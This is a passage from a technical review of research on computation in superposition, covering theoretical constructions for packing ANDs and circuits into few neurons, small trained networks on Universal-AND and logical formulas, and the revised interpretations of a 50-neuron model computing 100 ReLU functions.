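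This limit applies when the outputs must fit back into the same narrow layer, as Adler and Shavit require. The 10,000 neurons in the Universal-AND example computed 50 million ANDs, although $d^2/\log d$ is only about 11 million, because the neuron count leaves out a readout with its own weights for each pair. *The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also gives every AND its own output unit and counts only the width of the stored vector. When a very small number $k$ of the $m$ features are active, a width between about $2k \log m$ and $16k \log m$ is enough for all pairs. Where the width falls in that range depends on whether the output threshold is tuned and on what counts as success. Making the expected number of errors vanish takes a wider vector than getting every output right with high probability.

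Adler and Shavit also gave a construction that nearly reaches their limit, with about $\sqrt{F} \log F$ neurons. When each input feeds only a few ANDs, the method assigns each AND a random set of neurons, called a codeword, and connects both of the AND's inputs to every neuron in the set. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) gives an example in which inputs 3 and 6 both connect to neurons 4 and 10. With a bias of −1, those two neurons are active when both inputs are on but not when only one is. Other codewords may include one of these neurons but rarely both, and longer codewords make the noise from such overlaps less important. Further steps spread out the remaining noise and remove it with a cutoff.

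With 10,000 neurons, and ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, this construction allows up to 100 million functions per layer, compared with 1 million for the construction of Hänni and colleagues. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) relates the difference to what passes between the stages. Hänni and colleagues' construction passes approximate linear readings and corrects them periodically, while the higher-capacity one cleans the values with a threshold after every stage. The basic version of the higher-capacity construction assumes that at most two inputs are on, and allowing $v$ of them multiplies the number of neurons by a factor of the order of $v 2^v \log m$. With ten active inputs, $v 2^v$ alone is 10,240, so the construction is little help in understanding layers where dozens of features are active together.

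### Fitting whole circuits into one network

Real networks presumably compute more than ANDs. In *Circuits in Superposition*, Bushnaq and Mendel of Apollo Research (2024) extended the idea to arbitrary small networks, or circuits. They wanted to pack $T$ circuits into one large network that runs at most $k$ of them on any input.

Each circuit gets its own random set of directions in the residual stream, the list of activations that every layer of the large network reads from and adds to. Each neuron of a circuit is copied onto several of the large network's neurons, and the readout averages the copies. Circuits share neurons, but if few circuits are active at once, most copies of any neuron hold the right value. The large network needs about $k$ times as many weights as all the circuits combined, up to logarithmic factors, where $k$ is the number of circuits active at once. If every circuit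 had its own neurons, a network of width 10,000 would fit 1,000 circuits of width 10. With shared neurons and ten circuits active at a time, the formula allows about 100,000.

The original calculation of errors over several layers turned out to be wrong. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (Linsefors and Bushnaq, 2025) explains that interference from active circuits leaks into inactive ones. An inactive circuit's weights still process this noise and pass it on, and some of it returns to the active circuits in the next layer. Because there are so many inactive circuits, this becomes the largest source of error, and in the original construction it grew out of control.

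In the revised construction, an inactive circuit must stay at exactly zero when slightly disturbed, which the flat part of the ReLU makes possible. Noise can then travel only through neurons that an active circuit is using. Two neurons from different circuits share at most one neuron of the large network, and the assignment changes at random from layer to layer so that the same circuits don't keep disturbing each other. The error in active circuits still grows, but only as the square root of the number of layers.

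The estimate of capacity survived better than the argument for it. If only the average error has to be small, it has the same form as before. If every active circuit has to work on every input, the limit becomes

$$T_{\max} \approx \frac{d^2}{k^2 w^2}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the width of the large network and $w$ that of a circuit. In the example above, this gives 10,000 circuits. Linsefors also coded a small version by hand and found that several vague assumptions about the circuits mattered a good deal in practice.

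### What the constructions predict about trained networks

These are all constructions, so they don't show what gradient descent finds, and Bushnaq and Mendel write that real networks "probably don't work exactly the way this construction does". They add that nobody knows whether real data are sparse in the way that would make such circuits useful. Hänni and colleagues assume that features are either on or off, and they acknowledge that their whole way of looking at computation could prove "thoroughly confused". But if trained networks do compute in superposition by methods like these, there should be evidence of it in their weights and in how they respond to interventions.

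The weights should be sparse, with each feature or circuit using a small fraction of the neurons. Linsefors and Bushnaq argue that any connection that carries a signal also carries noise, so a circuit that used most of the layer would pick up too much noise. A small fraction can still be many neurons. Hänni and colleagues expect few features to use just one neuron or a handful, and their error correction would spread a feature over about 100 neurons in a layer of 10,000.

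A network with sparse weights can still have many neurons active at once. About 20% of neurons in GPT-2 are active on a typical input, far more than in the revised circuit construction. But two neurons can together compute $\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x - 1)$, which is flat below 0 and above 1, so they can suppress noise even when both are active.

The argument for sparse weights also depends on noise from earlier layers. A single layer with clean inputs has little noise to suppress, and the random network that computes Universal-AND has no sparse weights. *Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) found dense circuits after training one-layer networks on that task. This result is therefore only weak evidence against sparse weights in deeper networks.

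Shared codewords would help to tell the two main constructions apart. In Adler and Shavit's scheme, two inputs should connect to many of the same neurons if the network needs their AND, but not if they are unrelated. In the Universal-AND construction, each input gets its connections independently, so related inputs overlap no more than they would by chance. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit report shared codewords in small networks trained on logical formulas, which favours Adler and Shavit's scheme for tasks where only some pairs of inputs matter.

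Finally, if a network suppresses interference, a small push to its activations should barely change the output, because later layers remove it, while a push too large for them to remove should have a much bigger effect. A network without such correction would respond roughly in proportion to the push from the start. Researchers have found plateaus in GPT-2, where small pushes have little effect, and Hänni and colleagues consider them weak evidence for error correction. However, later layers could be insensitive to small pushes for reasons unrelated to superposition.

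## Do small trained networks find the solutions that theorists construct?

The constructions for computing in superposition predict particular patterns of weights, so researchers can test them by training a small network on a suitable task and looking at its weights. They have done this with Universal-AND, a list of famous names and logical formulas. The results agree only partly with the theory and depend heavily on what the task requires.

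### Universal-AND with trained weights

Newgas trained networks with 100 inputs, exactly three of them on at a time, and typically 1,000 ReLU neurons. A second set of weights, the readout, turned the neurons' activations into an answer for each of the 4,950 pairs of inputs. The readout had millions of weights, so only neurons were in short supply.

When three inputs are on, 3 of the 4,950 pairs have both inputs on, 291 have one on, and 4,656 have neither on. A network that always output 0 would be right more than 99.9% of the time. Newgas therefore weighted the errors so that the three kinds of pair counted equally in the loss, which made an error on a pair with both inputs on count 1,552 times as much as an error on a pair with neither on. Training also used weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

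Newgas calls this "compressed computation", meaning that a network must compute more nonlinear functions than it has neurons, and keeps "computation in superposition" for networks whose inputs already overlap. These networks do compute in superposition in the broader sense of that term. Elsewhere, as in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, "compressed computation" names one particular model with 50 neurons and 100 functions.

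Hänni and colleagues construct a sparse network in which each weight is 1 with a small probability and otherwise 0. The trained weights also took two values, with no visible pattern across inputs, but neither value was zero. A typical neuron had a weight of about 0.1 for three quarters of the inputs and about −0.25 for the rest. Every neuron therefore responded to every input and contributed to every output.

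Sorting the neurons into four classes by their weights for any two inputs shows how such a layer computes the AND of those inputs. The table gives the activation of a neuron in each class when no other input is on, with an illustrative bias of 0.05.

| Class | Weights for the two inputs | Share of neurons | (0,0) | (0,1) | (1,0) | (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.1 | 56% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
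| B1 | 0.1, −0.25 | 19% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| B2 | −0.25, 0.1 | 19% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.25, −0.25 | 6% | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4(A + C − B1 − B2) | | | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is the AND of the two inputs. Each letter in it stands for the average activation of one class, so neurons in small classes need larger individual readout weights. Newgas saw this in the trained readout, where class C neurons had the largest weights.

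The cancellation doesn't depend on these particular numbers. If the second input is off, its weight makes no difference, so class A behaves like B1 and class C like B2, and the combination is zero. The same holds if the first input is off. When both are on, the ReLU turns the negative sum in class C into zero, so nothing offsets the large activation in class A. Without the ReLU, the combination would still cancel, because A and C together receive the same total input as B1 and B2. The third active input adds noise to each neuron, and the readout reduces this noise by averaging over many neurons.

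Other combinations of the same four classes give other functions. For example, (20/3)(B1 + B2) − (40/3)C is the XOR of the two inputs, although nobody trained the network to compute XOR. Newgas suggests that this may be why researchers can often read XORs of unrelated features from language models.

### Why the dense weights won

Newgas explains the preference for dense weights by comparing the noise in the two circuits. Let $d$ be the number of neurons, $m$ the number of inputs, $s$ the number of inputs that are on, and $p$ the probability that a neuron has the larger of the two weights for a given input. The sparse circuit reads an AND by averaging the $dp^2$ neurons that connect to both inputs. The other active inputs give each neuron a variance of about $sp$, so the variance of the average is about

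$$\frac{sp}{dp^2} = \frac{s}{dp}$$

In the theoretical construction $p = \log^2 m/\sqrt{d}$, which makes this $s/(\sqrt{d}\,\log^2 m)$. The dense circuit averages over all the neurons, and its variance is of the order of $s^2/d$. It has an extra factor of $s$ because noise also blurs the bend in the ReLU that the circuit relies on, so the readout has to amplify a weaker signal. Comparing the two, the dense circuit should win when

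$$s < \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\log^2 m}$$

With 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, the right-hand side is about 1.5 (using natural logarithms), below the three inputs that were on. The formula therefore favours the sparse circuit, but training found the dense one in this experiment. The prediction would reverse at about 4,000 neurons, yet Newgas found the dense circuit at almost every width. An earlier account of the same work, *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, leaves open whether the measured loss follows the formula.

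The formula fails here because it ignores constant factors and uses a value of $p$ that Hänni and colleagues chose for a proof about very large networks. At this size, that value is 0.67, which isn't sparse. We can instead calculate each circuit's average squared error directly. The figures below are for 1,000 neurons and three active inputs, with the three kinds of pair weighted equally, as in training. For the circuits with two-valued weights, the readout is A + C − B1 − B2, scaled so it averages 1 when both inputs are on.

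| Circuit | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Naive solution: 1,000 pairs get a neuron each, and the rest always get the answer 0 | 0.27 |
| Adding 0.4 for each input of the pair that is on | 0.067 |
| Weights 0 and 1, with the theoretical $p$ of 0.67 | 0.062 |
| Weights 0 and 1, with the best $p$, about 0.2 | 0.011 |
| Weights −0.25 and 0.1, with a $p$ of 0.75 | 0.005 |

The dense circuit has the lowest error, about half that of the best circuit with weights 0 and 1. Both errors are proportional to $1/d$ if $p$ stays fixed, so adding neurons would not change this ratio. Newgas was right about which circuit is better at this size, but not because of the difference in growth rates.

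This advantage disappears when many inputs are on. With ten active inputs, the same dense weights give an error of roughly 0.18, which is worse than adding 0.4 for each input. Newgas found that training shifted towards cruder solutions from about ten active inputs upwards, especially in networks with no more neurons than inputs. Some of these networks learned to add about 0.4 for each active input, which needs no nonlinearity. The number makes sense because $a = 0.4$ minimises $(1-2a)^2 + a^2$, the sum of the squared errors for pairs with two inputs on and with one. Other networks left the first layer at its starting values and relied entirely on the readout.

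Weight decay also favours dense circuits, because it penalises the squares of the weights. Ten weights of 0.1 add up to 1 but incur a tenth of the penalty of one weight of 1. This may be why Newgas never found a network that gave each pair its own neuron, even with 4,950 neurons, when that solution would have been exact.

Training the first layer mattered little. When Newgas froze it at random values and trained only the readout, the readout weights followed a similar pattern and the loss was worse only by a constant factor. Hänni and colleagues had already proved that a wide layer of random weights is enough, and the readout in their proof, which depends on whether the signs match, is exactly A + C − B1 − B2. The learned solution closely resembles this random construction, though it differs from the sparse one in the same paper, so Newgas's summary that it does not correspond to theoretical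 constructions is too strong.

The exact two-valued pattern may also be specific to this experiment. The weights were less neatly two-valued when the number of active inputs varied between examples, and Newgas doesn't expect to see the pattern outside toy models.

### Eight athletes and six neurons

Universal-AND requires computing the AND of every pair of inputs, but a network that remembers facts needs only particular pairs. In 2026, two researchers studied this with the names of eight famous athletes. The network receives a first name and a last name and should output 1 if they belong to the same person. It should accept "Babe Ruth" and "Peyton Manning" but reject "Peyton Ruth". One neuron per athlete would solve the task, but the researchers hand-wrote a network that needs only six.

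In this network, called additive, each athlete has a code of three binary digits. Neurons 1, 2 and 3 each handle the four athletes with a 1 in the first, second or third place, respectively. Neurons 4, 5 and 6 handle those with a 0 in the same places. Each neuron has a weight of 1 for the first and last names of its four athletes and a bias of −1, so it is active only if both names in the input belong to its athletes. Each active neuron outputs 1, and the network accepts the name if the outputs add up to more than 2.5.

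| Input | Codes of the two names | Active neurons | Votes minus 2.5 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peyton Manning | 101, 101 | 1, 3, 5 | 0.5 | Famous |
| Peyton Ruth | 101, 111 | 1, 3 | −0.5 | Not famous |
| Babe Jordan | 111, 000 | none | −2.5 | Not famous |

A pair gets one vote for each place where its two codes agree, so only a matching pair gets all three. A list of 64 athletes needs six-digit codes and therefore 12 neurons. For four athletes, the method needs four neurons, as many as if each athlete had their own.

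When the researchers trained a layer of six neurons on the task, a couple of neurons did add evidence for famous names in this way. Others formed pairs that used a subtractive method, which the researchers hadn't anticipated. Each first name gets a score, and the matching last name gets the opposite score. If Babe has a score of 1, Ruth has −1, and if Peyton has 2, Manning has −2. The scores of a famous name add up to zero, while those of "Peyton Ruth" add up to 2 − 1 = 1. The two neurons in a pair compute $\text{ReLU}(x)$ and $\text{ReLU}(-x)$, where $x$ is the total score, and both count against the name. Together they give $|x|$, as in the two-neuron network for absolute values, so the evidence against a name is zero only when its scores cancel.

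The researchers then wrote a network that uses only the subtractive method. It needs two neurons however long the list is, as long as no first name or surname appears twice. If the list included Michael Jordan, Michael Phelps and DeAndre Jordan, for example, the scores that made those three cancel would also make "DeAndre Phelps" cancel.

A long list also requires very precise weights, because every name needs its own score and close scores are easy to confuse. In the additive network, all weights are 1, and matching and mismatched names always differ by at least one vote. Adding random noise of about 10% to each weight of a trained subtractive network lowered its accuracy, although further training restored it.

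Training found the two-neuron solution reliably only with help, such as negative starting scores or a suitable step-size schedule. These networks also used a variant of the ReLU that lets through a small fraction of each negative value. Gradient descent can therefore learn the two-neuron solution, but not from every starting point.

The subtractive method discards the athlete's identity. Every famous name leaves both neurons at zero, so a later layer that received only these activations could not distinguish Babe Ruth from Peyton Manning. In the additive network, each athlete activates a different set of three neurons, which a later layer could use to look up the athlete's sport. The researchers therefore expect larger networks to use the additive method where later computation depends on who the person is.

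They have not tested this, and one mixed network of six neurons is weak evidence for it. A transformer can also keep the athlete's identity in its residual stream, which carries earlier activations past each layer. A later layer might still read "Babe" and "Ruth" from there, but it would have to combine them again.

### Reading codes from the weights

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit propose that networks generally compute logical functions with codes like those in the additive network. They call this feature channel coding. Each feature that a layer computes has a codeword, and all the inputs to that feature connect to the neurons in the codeword with the same pattern of signs. In the athlete network, "Babe" and "Ruth" both connect to neurons 1, 2 and 3. An input that belongs to several features connects to all of their codewords.

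This claim is more specific than superposition, which does not specify which features should overlap. Under superposition, "Babe" and "Ruth" could have nearly perpendicular directions, but under feature channel coding they must share the neurons where the network combines them. The codeword determines only which inputs are combined. The function the network then computes, such as an AND, depends on other things, including the biases.

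The hypothesis is about the signs of the weights, so researchers can look for codewords without running the network. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit found codewords in small networks with one hidden layer, trained to compute logical formulas made of ANDs of pairs of inputs. The codes emerged during training, closely tracking the improvement in the network's performance.

In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tested whether less crowded codes make a network more accurate. One of their formulas has 32 inputs in eight clauses. Each clause is the AND of four inputs, and the formula is true if any clause is true. They counted a neuron as part of a clause's code if it had positive weights for all four of the clause's inputs, a negative bias and a positive output weight. A network with eight neurons reached 78.7% accuracy and had clear codes for only four of the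 eight clauses.

They then split each neuron in two and divided its inputs between the halves, which gave the network 16 neurons but no more nonzero weights than before. After further training, the network reached 99.4% accuracy if the split had kept each clause's inputs together and 88.7% if it was random. All eight clauses had clear codes after the split by clause, but the codes were weaker after the random split.

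The clear codes after the split by clause are not strong evidence for the hypothesis, because the researchers had grouped the right inputs themselves. The random split is a fairer test because it uses no knowledge of the formula, and it still raised accuracy by ten points. Kong and colleagues explain the improvement by counting the neurons that connect to every input of two different clauses. Splitting each neuron into $\alpha$ parts reduces the expected number of these neurons by a factor of $\alpha^{2k-1}$, where $k$ is the number of inputs per clause. For a two-way split and clauses of four inputs, the factor is 128.

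A random split also breaks up useful connections. By chance, only about one of the 16 new neurons keeps all four inputs of a given clause, and some clauses have no such neuron. This probably explains much of the gap between 88.7% and 99.4%.

Eight neurons, one per clause, are enough to compute this formula exactly, because a neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 - 3)$ is active only when its clause is true. Gradient descent didn't find this solution, and the network got about a fifth of the test cases wrong. Training produced interference between clauses even though the network had enough neurons to give each clause its own, whereas theorists usually explain shared neurons by a shortage.

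### What pushes training one way or the other

These tasks differ most clearly in what the output has to preserve. Universal-AND treats all pairs alike, so no two inputs have a special reason to share neurons. The logical formulas need only some combinations, and codewords appeared for those. The athlete task needed only a single yes or no, and part of the network used a method that discards everything else. In *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* (2026), a small ReLU network had to show which of many tokens (words or word fragments) were active. It learned to assign each token a sparse set of neurons, much as the additive method does. This task requires keeping the tokens' identities, so the result fits the same pattern.

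The loss can change which solution a network learns even when the task stays the same. If Newgas had weighted all pairs equally, always answering 0 would have given an average squared error of only about 0.0006. The dense circuit's error would have been about 0.012, most of it from small errors on thousands of inactive pairs. The naive solution, which gives 1,000 pairs a neuron each, would have reduced the 0.0006 by a fifth, so it too would have been better than the dense circuit. Changing how the loss penalises large errors can also change the solution. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) found that the 50-neuron model learned the naive solution under squared error and sparse codewords under the fourth power of the error.

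The effect of width depended on the task. Extra neurons made the codes for logical formulas clearer, but in Universal-AND they only lowered the error of the same dense circuit. In the athlete task, six neurons were enough for a network to use two methods at once, while networks with two neurons used only the subtractive one.

Sparsity matters mainly because sharing neurons stops being worthwhile when too many inputs are active. For the dense circuit, this happened at around ten active inputs.

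These comparisons are also between experiments that differed in several ways at once. Shi and colleagues conclude that it is still unclear under what conditions training finds such solutions. Training the same network on Universal-AND while requiring fewer and fewer of the pairs could test the explanation based on what the output must preserve. If feature channel coding is right, inputs that the network still has to combine should come to share more neurons than inputs it no longer has to combine. *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem* lists training on a subset of the pairs among the experiments that nobody had tried.

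## Does the 100-function, 50-neuron model compute in superposition?

The effect of the loss is clearest in one small model, whose interpretation researchers have revised twice. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced it in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), where 50 ReLU neurons seemed to compute 100 ReLU functions. Later that year, a second paper argued that the network performed well for another reason. A third paper, from 2026, reported that a network trained differently does seem to compute in superposition. Stefan Heimersheim is an author of all three papers.

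### A network that beat the naive solution

Braun and colleagues wanted a test case for a method that splits a network's weights into separate mechanisms, so they needed a network with more functions than neurons. The input is a list of 100 numbers, most of them zero and the rest drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1. For each input $x_i$, the network should return $x_i + \text{ReLU}(x_i)$.

A fixed random matrix $W_E$ assigns each input its own unit vector in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. The 50 neurons read from this stream and add their results to it. Each output is the dot product of the resulting stream with the corresponding input's vector. Since the stream already carries $x_i$, the neurons only have to add $\text{ReLU}(x_i)$.

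The naive solution gives 50 of the functions a neuron each and ignores the other 50. When an ignored input is active, the output is too low by $\text{ReLU}(x)$, and the average squared error is

$$\frac{1}{2}\int_{-1}^{1} \text{ReLU}(x)^2\,dx = \frac{1}{2}\int_{0}^{1} x^2\,dx = \frac{1}{6}$$

The other 50 functions have no error, so the average over all 100 is 1/12, or 0.0833. The error here is the mean squared error divided by $p$, the probability that an input is active, so that networks trained at different sparsities can be compared. The trained network's error was about 0.06. Its weights also seemed similar across all 100 functions, with several neurons contributing to each.

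Braun and colleagues called this result "compressed computation" because they suspected that the solution depended less on sparse inputs than computation in superposition should, but they could not settle the question. They said they chose a stream of 1,000 dimensions because the trained network beat the naive solution at that width, while narrower streams caused more interference.

### How the residual connection lowered the loss

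In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat and colleagues traced the advantage to the residual stream. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions are only approximately perpendicular, with a typical overlap of about 0.03. If the first input is 1, the stream therefore also adds about 0.03 or −0.03 to each of the other 99 outputs, where the right answer is 0. The network can lower its loss by cancelling these errors, so the neurons' actual target is

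$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) + Mx, \qquad M = 1 - W_E W_E^\top$$

Here 1 is the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged. The mixing matrix $M$ adds a little of every other input to each output's target. When Bhagat and colleagues trained a plain one-layer network directly on this target, they got the same results as with the original model.

Extra noise in the target can help a network, but not one that uses the naive solution and ignores the mixing. That network would have a loss of about 0.12 instead of 0.083. A small example with two functions and one neuron shows how a different solution can benefit from the noise.

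Suppose the neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ and sends half of its activation to each output. Without mixing, the input (1, 0) gives (½, ½) where the target is (1, 0), so the squared error is ½. The error is also ½ for (0, 1). A neuron dedicated to the first function has an error of 0 on (1, 0) and 1 on (0, 1). Its average is also ½, so sharing the neuron does not reduce the average error.

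Now suppose that 0.3 of each input is added to the other output's target. On (1, 0) the target becomes (1, 0.3), which is closer to what a shared neuron can produce. If the neuron sends 0.65 of its activation to each output, the squared error falls to 0.245. Negative inputs now produce some error too, because on (−1, 0) the target is (0, −0.3) and the neuron outputs zero, but this error is only 0.09. Averaged over positive and negative inputs, the loss drops from 0.25 to 0.17. Yet the neuron still computes only one function, and its activation doesn't show which input was active.

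Something similar happens with 100 functions. For a positive input, the target is $(1 + M)x$, and 50 neurons can reproduce at most 50 independent directions of it. Without mixing, all 100 directions are equally strong, so losing 50 of them costs half of the total. Mixing makes some directions stronger than others, and the network can keep the 50 strongest. For a random symmetric $M$ whose entries have a typical size of $\sigma$, and with neurons that stay silent on negative inputs, the loss with one active input is roughly

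$$L(\sigma) \approx \frac{1}{12} - 1.4\,\sigma + 25\,\sigma^2$$

The second term is the gain from keeping the strongest directions, and the third is the penalty for mixing that the network cannot reproduce. The formula has a minimum of 0.063, at $\sigma \approx 0.028$. In the original model, $\sigma$ was about 0.032, for which the formula gives 0.064. This value is close to the 0.06 the network reached, and achieving it requires no computation in superposition.

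The experiments fit this explanation well. Bhagat and colleagues trained networks with values of $\sigma$ from 0 to 0.08. As $\sigma$ grew, the loss fell almost linearly at first, then rose again at large values. With $M = 0$, the networks did not beat the naive solution. Replacing the original $M$ with a random symmetric matrix gave almost exactly the same loss, so the only feature of the original embedding that mattered was the size of its overlaps.

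Braun and colleagues had suggested that the residual connection helped training find a good solution but was not the source of the low loss. To test this, Bhagat and colleagues trained a network with mixing, then continued training it on clean targets. The loss immediately rose to or above the naive level. This is good evidence against the suggestion, because the network started from the solution that was supposed to be hard to find.

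The weights also reflected the mixing matrix $M$. A symmetric matrix has a set of perpendicular directions that it only stretches, shrinks or flips, each by its own factor, called an eigenvalue. The neurons mostly read from and wrote to the 50 directions where $M$ has its largest eigenvalues. When Bhagat and colleagues passed the strongest directions of $1 + M$ through the network's two weight matrices, only about the first 50 came out intact.

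Bhagat and colleagues then tried to build the network from $M$ without training. They factorised $1 + M$ into two matrices, one with no negative entries, and used that one as the input weights. The resulting network beat the naive solution over a narrower range of $\sigma$ than trained networks did, and its loss was higher. Its weights were also less sparse and related to $M$ in a different way. So the mixing matrix explains why the network could beat the naive solution, but they did not work out exactly how the trained weights use it.

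They did explain why the solution had seemed to depend so little on sparsity. Braun and colleagues had tested each network only at the sparsity it was trained on. Testing each network over a range of sparsities revealed two kinds. Those trained with $p$ below about 0.05 shared neurons among all the functions and did badly on dense inputs. Those trained with $p$ above about 0.2 mostly gave half the functions a neuron each and added a roughly constant amount to the outputs of the rest. A hand-coded version of this second solution matched or beat the trained networks.

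### Why squared error gives no reason to share neurons

If only one input is active at a time, no network of this kind (without biases and with a linear readout) can beat the naive solution under squared error, so the failure at $M = 0$ does not mean that gradient descent missed a better solution.

To see why, suppose that one input is active with a value of 1, and the network returns it with strength $c$, where 1 would be correct. If all 100 functions share the 50 neurons, there is also interference in the other 99 outputs. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* proves a lower limit on this interference for any linear readout. For $F$ features and $d$ neurons, the squared interference from one active feature, summed over the other outputs, is on average at least $c^2(F-d)/d$. Here that is simply $c^2$, so the total squared error is at least

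$$(1-c)^2 + c^2$$

This is smallest at $c = \tfrac12$, where it equals ½. The naive solution also averages ½, because it has no error on half of the functions and an error of 1 on the other half. Computing half of the functions exactly therefore gives the same squared error as computing all of them at half strength with interference.

Sharing a neuron between functions can also lose signal when several inputs are active. A negative input can lower the neuron's activation and cancel part of the signal from a positive one, which can't happen when a neuron serves only one function. This loss probably pushes training towards ignoring half of the functions.

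The linear readout also matters. Shi and colleagues calculate that when two features share one dimension in opposite directions and a ReLU follows the readout, the expected squared error is only $2p^2$, compared with $p$ for dropping one feature. The 50-neuron model has no ReLU after the readout, so all of the interference reaches the outputs.

Raising the errors to the fourth power instead of squaring them breaks the tie. Fifty errors of 0.1 sum to 0.5 when squared, but only 0.005 when raised to the fourth power. If the interference is spread evenly over the other 99 outputs, the error becomes $(1-c)^4 + c^4/99$. The table compares the two solutions for one active input of 1, with the best $c$ for each.

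| Solution | Squared error | Fourth power of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the functions get a neuron each | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All functions share the neurons evenly | 0.5, at $c = 0.5$ | 0.006, at $c = 0.82$ |

By the same calculation, sharing gives a lower loss for every exponent above 2. At exponent 2, which is squared error and the usual choice for tasks of this kind, sharing makes no difference to the loss.

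### Codewords under the fourth power

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim therefore made two changes to the model. They removed the residual connection, so that the target was exactly $\text{ReLU}(x)$ with no mixing, and they trained on the fourth power of the error. Each input was active with probability 0.02, so two were active on average. With squared error and no residual connection, the network still learned the naive solution. With the fourth power, its errors were nearly the same for all 100 functions, with a spread of about 3% of the average error, compared with 100% for the network trained on squared error. Exponents of 2.5, 3, 6 and 8 gave similarly even errors.

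The naive solution had about 28 times the fourth-power loss of this network, and adding a constant to the ignored outputs reduced that only to 26 times. Because the fourth power magnifies differences, a 28-fold difference in loss means the naive solution's typical error was about 2.3 times as large.

Each input has large positive weights of about 0.34 to five to seven neurons, which are its codeword, and small negative weights of about −0.02 to the rest. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. A positive input activates its codeword and pushes all the other neurons slightly below zero, where the ReLU sets them to zero. A negative input turns off its codeword and barely activates the other neurons, so the output stays near the correct value of zero.

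The output weights are close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, the standard way to undo a linear map as closely as possible. The network therefore reads each function from roughly the same neurons it wrote to. When one input is positive and the rest are zero, the network returns about 0.81 of that input's value, close to the 0.82 in the table. Returning less than the full value reduces interference in the many outputs that should be zero.

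To check whether the codewords identify the functions, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations that one input produced on its codeword onto another input's codeword. For every pair of codewords of equal length, the largest output was then the one for the second codeword. This shows that the output depends on which neurons are active and not on the exact pattern of their activations. But the test is not very demanding, because the output weights already match the codewords, so it would have been surprising if another output had been the largest. The test also does not check whether the output had the right size.

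A better test of the account is to build a network from it and see how well it performs. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim kept only the list of codewords and described everything else with three numbers: one weight for neurons in the codeword, one for neurons outside it, and the scale of the pseudoinverse. The rebuilt network had 1.13 times the loss of the trained one. They then replaced the codewords with artificial ones of five neurons each.

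| Codewords | Other weights | Loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Three numbers | 1.90 |
| Every neuron in equally many codewords | Three numbers | 1.67 |
| Random, then adjusted to overlap less | Three numbers | 1.36 |
| Every neuron in equally many codewords, then adjusted to overlap less | Three numbers | 1.12 |
| From the trained network | Three numbers | 1.13 |
| From the trained network | Three numbers for the input weights and pseudoinverse, then a trained readout | 1.06 |
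| From the trained network | Each input weight fitted separately, with a pseudoinverse readout | 1.05 |

The best artificial codewords did slightly better than the trained network's own, so it seems to matter little which neurons serve which function. It matters more that the codewords overlap little and spread the functions evenly across the neurons.

The account doesn't fully explain the remaining gap of 12 or 13%, though this corresponds to only about 3% in the size of a typical error. The large input weights vary, and making them equal harms performance. Neurons that belong to more codewords tend to have smaller weights, which accounts for about 67% of the variation. However, when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted the weights for an artificial code in which every neuron belonged to the same number of codewords, the weights varied almost as much. The small differences between the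 trained readout and a pseudoinverse are also unexplained.

The objection to the original model does not apply here, because without a residual connection there is no mixing term. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim put the random 1,000-dimensional embedding back, still without the residual connection, training found the same solution. They again found fairly even errors in a network with 1,000 functions and 500 neurons, but did not look for codewords there.

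### What the fourth-power network does better

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* reports an independent replication. It covers networks with 50 to 400 neurons, trained on the same task with two or four times as many functions as neurons. In every case, the loss function determined the kind of solution. At 50 neurons and $p = 0.01$, the networks trained on squared error had a mean squared error of 0.00083, which equals $p/12$, the error of the naive solution. The networks trained on the fourth power of the error had a mean squared error of 0.00119, 43% higher.

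The fourth-power networks were much better by another measure. The same paper set each active input to 1 and checked whether the outputs above ½ were exactly those for the active inputs. With one active input, the networks trained on squared error passed only 49% of the time, because they ignored about half of the functions. The fourth-power networks passed every time, even with three active inputs. Whether the 50 neurons "compute" 100 functions therefore depends on what the outputs are for. The naive solution is better on average if a later step needs accurate values, but the shared solution is better if that step only needs to know which inputs are active.

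The computation is also very simple. Each output depends on only one input, and the only nonlinear step is setting negative values to zero. If inputs were never negative, the network would only need to store 100 features in 50 dimensions and read them back. In the test with three active inputs, none of them negative, a linear readout that skipped the ReLU was also right every time. The random sparse codes that Hänni and colleagues designed do more, because they compute the AND of pairs of inputs. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call their network an apparent instance of these codes but describe the match as "suggestive rather than exact".

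I would count this as computation in superposition under the usual definition, because the network approximates 100 nonlinear functions with 50 neurons and depends on sparse inputs to do so.

 That label says little about whether networks can combine features in the same way.

### Codewords for identifying active inputs

In the same year, Gibson's *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* found codewords with a different loss and a task that depends only on which inputs are active. A small one-layer network receives $k$ random tokens from a vocabulary much larger than its residual stream. Each token has a random positive strength, which the network should ignore. The network should assign a probability of $1/k$ to each of the $k$ tokens and zero to every other token. The loss was the KL divergence, which measures how far the network's probabilities are from the targets.

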